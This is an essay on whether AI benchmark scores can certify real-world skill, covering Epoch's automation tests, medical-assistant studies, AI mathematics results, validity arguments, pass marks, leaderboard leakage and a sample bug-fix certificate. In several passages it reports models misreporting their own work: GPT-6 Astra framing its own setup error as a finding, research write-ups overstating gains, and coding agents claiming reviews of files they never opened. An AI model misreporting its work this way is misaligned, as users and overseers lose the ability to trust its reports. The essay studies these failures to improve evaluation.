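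Epoch AI, a research group, judged models by the standard it applies to its own staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks such as designing a graphic and planning a research project. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

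Meeting 65 percent of the requirements therefore didn't make 65 percent of the work usable. If a report needs ten things to be right, and a model gets each right 65 percent of the time independently, only about 1 report in 75 will need no correction. Real faults aren't independent, but the average score across requirements will still almost always be higher than the share of work that someone could use unchanged.

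The test also omits a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that job. A benchmark that drops each task once models master it will understate how much work they have taken over.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks. Their falling short doesn't show that the index ranked the models in the wrong order. Epoch AI has also warned that the recent speedup in benchmark progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and may be less general than it looks.

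### Inventing a training method

Research is a harder case, because the right answer may not exist yet. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked two models to improve on existing ways of training AI, and compared their inventions with a recent human method to which the models hadn't been exposed. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models came closer but didn't match it. They had already been exposed to the method, so their results partly test memory.

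Epoch could measure the gain because it had a human result for comparison. A company that wanted a new method would have no such result, and would have to rely on the model's account of its own success. But the models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

A single research problem can't show how well models do research in general. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, so its failure here wasn't due to a general inability to produce new ideas. Testing training methods is slower and more expensive than checking a proof, and the results are noisier.

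### Medical exams and real patients

Models did well on medical licensing questions years before anyone knew whether they could help patients. *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. Each person read a description of a medical problem and decided what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

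When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time, while people using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time, compared with less than 44.2 percent for people using them. On both measures, people with a model did no better than the control group.

Bean and colleagues compared models' accuracy on medical exam questions with the accuracy of people who used the models to assess the same conditions. In some cases, the models scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while the people using them scored below 20. People often left out important symptoms, and didn't always pick out the right suggestion when a model made it. An exam question avoids both problems because the examiner has already selected the facts and listed the possible answers.

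The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes simulated cases in which Microsoft's MAI-DxO system started with little information and had to question the patient and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

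This is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, and the system's lead is too large to dismiss as skill at the test format. But a simulated patient answers the question it receives, without forgetting when the pain started or giving up halfway through. The physicians were also generalists, who in practice would refer many of the hardest cases to a specialist.

The two studies differ in the models, the cases and the source of the patient's answers, so they don't show how much of the contrast comes from two years of progress. A trial that gave patients MAI-DxO at home would help. Until then, Microsoft's result supports using such a system alongside a doctor more strongly than it supports giving it to the public.

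### Theorems with no answer key

Mathematics provides the best evidence that high scores reflect more than test skill. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems besides the Riemann hypothesis. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a model that had adopted the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove the wrong answer. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude on the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Claude constructed a counterexample, and proof-checking software verified it.

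No answer key or training text contained these results, and the proofs are themselves useful mathematical work rather than predictors of it. Test skill alone therefore can't explain what these models do in mathematics. Some of their benchmark points may still come from remembered answers, and the theorems don't show whether the ability came from practice on contest problems or was already there from pretraining. The theorems are also weak evidence of skill with invoices, because an open problem in mathematics, like a benchmark question, has a precise statement and an answer that software can often check.

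The theorems also don't measure reliability. Newspapers report successful proofs and not failed attempts, so a model that solved one famous problem in a thousand would look brilliant. OpenAI's October 6 release is unusual because there is also a figure for how many problems were tried. According to Retraction Watch, the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the number tried at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt.

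That is a success rate of about 9 percent, but it isn't the chance that the model will solve the next problem a mathematician gives it. The 372 include partial progress, and the rate depends on which 4,000 problems OpenAI chose. A list with more obscure questions that nobody had seriously attempted might have produced a much higher rate. The same model would presumably succeed far more often on ordinary university mathematics.

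Whether a 9 percent success rate is good depends on how much work it takes to find the failures. If software can check every answer, ruling out the other 91 percent takes little more than computing time. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. If an expert has to spend a day on each answer, finding one success takes about 11 days, and some errors will still get through. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

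## What would a benchmark need in order to certify a skill?

A developer comparing two training methods only needs to know which one gives the better model, and can use inaccurate scores as long as higher scores go with better models. To certify a skill, a benchmark must also get the level of the score right, because a company that plans to let a model work unsupervised needs to know how often it will fail. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo argues that defenders of benchmarks usually have the developer's use in mind, while critics have the company's.

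The philosopher Michael Scriven made a similar distinction in 1967 between formative evaluation, which helps people improve something while building it, and summative evaluation, which judges the finished product. Koyejo adds that mistakes in the two harm different people. A lab that misreads a score during development mostly wastes its own training run, while wrongly approving a finished model usually harms users who had no part in the test.

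A company can reduce that risk by running a pilot before it commits to a system. A regulator often has to decide before anyone uses the system, and developers will prepare for whatever test the rules specify. Koyejo points out that certificates exist in narrow fields such as aviation and medical devices, but nobody has a general one for open-ended AI systems.

### From a score to a claim

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it listed a score of 87 percent on the science benchmark GPQA under "graduate-level reasoning". In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, the researcher Anka Reuel notes that one reader might conclude from this that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high school homework. GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so it supports some conclusions much better than others.

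In psychology, a validity argument is the case for drawing a particular conclusion from a test score. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start with the claim and ask how far it goes beyond what the test measured. If a GPQA score is used to claim only that a model can answer multiple-choice science questions, an examiner has to check that GPQA covers the relevant sciences properly and that the results hold for questions from other sources. If the claim is that the model would pass a doctoral qualifying exam, the examiner needs evidence that GPQA scores predict results on such exams.

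A claim about reasoning in general is harder to support, because nobody can measure reasoning directly. Supporting it requires a theory of what reasoning consists of, and evidence that GPQA scores rise and fall with other measures of reasoning rather than with measures of something else, such as memory. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that a test may support a narrower claim even if it fails to support this broad one.

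Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide the argument into steps. Someone who wants to use a score to decide whether to rely on a model has to show that:

- the score reflects how the model would do on an endless supply of similar questions, which requires a large enough random sample that the developer hasn't trained on;
- the model does about as well on other tests of the same task;
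- the questions and the scoring rule capture the task that people care about;
- the pass mark reflects the costs and benefits of using the model, treats different groups fairly, and doesn't cause harmful side effects.

If any one of these fails, so does the conclusion, however good the evidence for the others. ImageNet's scoring rule was a weak point. The original contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses. A model could get full marks on a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer" by guessing that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. Another model that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer and a street sign would get nothing, even if the dog was standing in a street. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how often a model will classify images correctly elsewhere.

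Small samples can make even a ranking unreliable. In a contest to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, 160 teams submitted models. When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, the winner for predicting school grades changed more than half the time. Reuel says that almost all the AI benchmarks her team reviewed failed to separate real differences from such noise.

### Setting the pass mark

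Salaudeen and colleagues warn that even a perfect measurement can lead to a bad decision if the pass mark is wrong. Suppose a good bug fix saves a company two hours, and a bad one that goes into use wastes eight. If p is the share of fixes that are good, the model is worth using when 2p > 8(1 − p), which means p > 0.8. If a programmer reviews every fix first, a bad one might waste only half an hour, and the model is worth using when p > 0.2. A model that is right half the time could therefore deserve a certificate for reviewed work but not for unreviewed work.

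Luck also affects the score, so an examiner who requires a true success rate of at least 80 percent has to set the pass mark above 80 percent. In the table, a model with a true success rate of exactly 80 percent has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching the pass mark.

| True success rate | Chance of passing: 87 of 100 tasks | Chance of passing: 334 of 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 4% |
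| 85% | 35% | 82% |
| 90% | 88% | Over 99% |

With 100 tasks, the examiner would wrongly reject a model with a true success rate of 85 percent about two-thirds of the time. Whoever sets the pass mark has to decide whether the sales developers lose when good models are rejected matter more than the losses users suffer when bad models pass.

The figures are for one attempt on unrelated tasks. If a developer could enter ten versions, each with a true rate of 80 percent and tested on fresh tasks, at least one would pass the longer test about a third of the time. If the 400 tasks came from 20 software projects, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same project, they would be about as informative as 138 unrelated tasks.

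### What the remedies fix, and what they cost

Keeping questions private stops developers from training on them directly, but published scores still reveal information about them. Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks*, describe this as the basic difficulty in running the leaderboards for MS MARCO, a set of search tests. *The Ladder* (2015) addresses the same problem in machine learning competitions generally.

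Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A contestant without a model could submit 100 sets of random answers, reverse the answers in every set that scored below half, and then submit the majority answer to each question. That final entry would score about 60 percent. An examiner can slow this leak of answers by limiting the number of entries or rounding the scores, but honest developers then get less feedback. Hiding the questions also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty ones, and it made no detectable difference to how quickly benchmarks saturated.

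Replacing the questions regularly limits how long a leak is useful. But the new questions may be harder or easier, which makes this year's pass mark hard to compare with last year's. Examiners can repeat some old questions in each new test to compare the difficulty of the two, although these are the ones most likely to have leaked.

An outside examiner can prevent a developer from choosing flattering settings or publishing only its best run. But an examiner who depends on developers for income has a reason to please them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues for public funding because private companies will invest too little in making a good benchmark when researchers, buyers and regulators can benefit from it without paying.

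Examiners can also measure score inflation with a matched audit test, much as Koretz and colleagues did when they brought back a school district's old exam. If models do clearly worse on an unpublished set of equally hard questions, examiners can base the certificate on the lower score. This roughly doubles the work of writing questions, and it won't catch shortcuts that work on both sets.

Ganhotra proposes an audit trail in which the developer or examiner would explain how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests impose, what they did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The audit trail would also include a separate score for any tasks that were cleaner than the rest. OpenAI published its findings about faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate scores with the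 faulty tasks excluded.

An audit trail gives readers a better chance of spotting a bad score, though it doesn't correct one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviewed 52 studies of how to evaluate AI, found agreement that reporting is a weak point. The review didn't cover tests of agents, where good practice is less settled.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* suggests combining private questions with an audit trail by keeping the questions in current use secret and publishing who wrote them, how the examiners check for leaks, and when they retire old questions. This seems a sensible compromise, and the examiners could also publish the retired questions in full.

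A trial where the model will be used comes closest to testing the claim itself, because the model has to deal with the company's own code, staff and vague requests. Ideally, the company would assign work at random to people with and without the model. But trials are slow, and the results may not apply to another company or to the next version of the model. Trials can also do harm if the model is bad. A company can avoid most of the harm by running the model alongside staff without using its output, but then it won't learn how staff would respond to the model's advice. This matters because the failures in the British medical study came largely from how people and models worked together.

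### Who can write the questions?

Several of these remedies need a steady supply of new questions. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang argue that good questions will become more expensive as models improve. A question helps rank models only if some pass it and others fail, so it has to be near the limit of what the best models can do. Writing such questions takes deep knowledge of a subject, an understanding of how models fail, and skill in designing tests, and few people have all three.

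Their evidence is pay data for more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who did AI training and evaluation work through the company micro1. On average, these professionals earned about 15 to 25 percent more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after allowing for field, credentials and experience.

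Since micro1 recruits and supplies such experts, it stands to gain if buyers accept the argument. The data do suggest that people who can do the hardest tasks are scarce. But the data cover training work as well as evaluation, and a comparison of easy and hard tasks doesn't show how the cost of a benchmark changes as models improve. Questions that most people find easy can also be useful, as *Humanity's First Exam* showed when it used them to expose unreliable models.

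Certifying a model for ordinary work may not require especially hard questions. An examiner needs questions that some of the best models fail in order to rank them, but certifying a model for routine bug fixing requires a fair sample of routine bugs, even if every leading model passes. A driving test is still useful even though most experienced drivers would pass it. A saturated benchmark could therefore still work as a certificate, provided its scores weren't inflated. The examiner would still need experts to judge the work, but they could be ordinary working programmers.

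### When the lab responds to the test

The choice of questions also affects what developers work on. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model this as a game in which a benchmark designer announces how much each item will count and a lab then decides where to spend its effort. With only one item, the best weight is

v = xw / (x + rs)

Here w is the value to society of each extra point of performance on the item, and x is how readily the lab can improve that performance for a given cost. r is the lab's dislike of risk, and s is the variance in its results from luck in training and testing.

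In response to a weight of v, the lab raises its expected performance by vx. The effort costs it v²x/2, and the risk costs it the equivalent of another v²rs/2. The designer wants to maximise the value of the improvement minus both costs:

wvx − v²x/2 − v²rs/2

Suppose w is 1, x is 4, and r and s are both 2. The best weight is then 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. At that weight, performance rises by 2, and effort and risk each subtract 0.5, so the net benefit is 1. At the full weight of 1, performance would rise by 4, but effort and risk would each subtract 2, leaving no net benefit. If the designer reduced the variance, s, from 2 to 0.5, perhaps by testing each model more times, the best weight would rise to 0.8 and the net benefit to 1.6.

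When a benchmark has many items, its designer also has to consider that effort on one may improve performance on others. Haupt and colleagues estimated the rule's inputs for a collection of standard benchmarks, using a survey of 1,500 workers to measure social value. By that measure, every mathematics question was less valuable than at least one general-knowledge question. Mathematics would presumably score higher if the measure included its value to science, which the researchers acknowledge leaving out. Their cost and variance estimates also come from models far smaller than today's best.

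A more serious weakness for certification is that the rule gives an item more weight when its answers leak, unless the designer recognises that the extra points are worthless and lowers w. A leak makes scores on the item very easy to improve and very reliable, so x goes up and s goes down.

### Giving less weight to scores that developers can game

Frankel and Kartik assume the opposite, that the extra effort is pure gaming. The weight buyers settle on is already the best one for the scores they see, so lowering it slightly barely harms their estimates. But lowering it also reduces the reward for gaming, which makes the scores more informative. Buyers would therefore do better to commit to a lower weight.

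If the benchmark in their example becomes twice as easy to manipulate, the weight that buyers settle on falls from 0.68 to 0.50, and the best weight to commit to falls from 0.59 to about 0.42. Taking every point at face value would then give an average squared error of 4, compared with 1 for ignoring the scores and 0.46 for using the best weight.

A certifying body, unlike competing buyers, could publish its rule in advance and keep to it. It might give a public benchmark less weight than its past accuracy seems to justify, and rely more on private tests and trials. Frankel and Kartik's exact weights don't carry over to a pass mark, because they studied rules in which every extra point earns the same reward. A pass mark concentrates the reward at one score, so developers just below it have the most reason to game the test. Their advice to give the benchmark less weight can also be wrong where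 the ability to prepare is itself useful, as it may have been for Brazil's university applicants.

### A certificate for fixing software bugs

Suppose an examiner wants to certify a model to fix bugs without a programmer reviewing each fix. The certificate might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Part | What the examiner would state |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 80% of the model's fixes are good enough to use without review |
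| Model | One named version, with a fixed agent setup and budget, and no web access |
| Tasks | Bugs in Python web projects that would take a maintainer up to four hours |
| Sample | One bug from each of 400 randomly chosen projects, with no solution available to the model or in its training data |
| Standard | Two maintainers, who don't know who wrote the fix, both accept it |
| Pass mark | 334 of 400, on the only attempt |
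| Serious errors | No fix opens a security hole or destroys data |
| Silent failures | How often the model reports success after failing |
| Outcome | How many accepted fixes cause trouble within three months |
| Expiry | After six months, or when the model or setup changes |

Maintainers have to judge the fixes because automatic tests are too lenient, as METR's study showed. But METR's maintainers would also have rejected about a third of the human-written changes, so a competent programmer might fail a test that requires 80 percent of fixes to be accepted. The examiner should therefore mix in human-written fixes and report how many the maintainers accept. If those also fall below the standard, either the maintainers are too strict or nobody's fixes should be used without review.

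The average success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are, so serious errors need their own limit. If the examiner finds no serious errors in 400 fixes, the true rate is probably below 0.75 percent. A single serious error would raise that upper bound to about 1.2 percent. Even 0.75 percent might be too high for a bank, and the examiner would need thousands of bugs to support a stricter limit.

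Silent failures matter because a company can send a bug to a programmer if the model admits that it couldn't fix it. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open every file, and in about four fifths of those it didn't tell the user. So roughly half of all reports were misleading. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with misleading reports as in runs where they opened every file. The study tested reviews rather than bug fixes, so the examiner would have to measure the rate of silent failures again for bug fixing.

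The three-month check tests whether the maintainers' approval predicts which fixes will cause trouble. If accepted fixes cause as much trouble as rejected ones would have, the maintainers are judging style rather than quality, and the certificate should lapse. The examiner would need to try some of the rejected fixes too, preferably in a copy of the software that no customer uses.

Having two maintainers spend half an hour each on every one of the 400 fixes would take 400 hours, not counting the time to review the human fixes or follow up the results. A company that fixes thousands of bugs a year might find that worth paying for. A smaller one would probably do better to keep a programmer reviewing the fixes, because the model would then need to be right only about a fifth of the time to be worth using.
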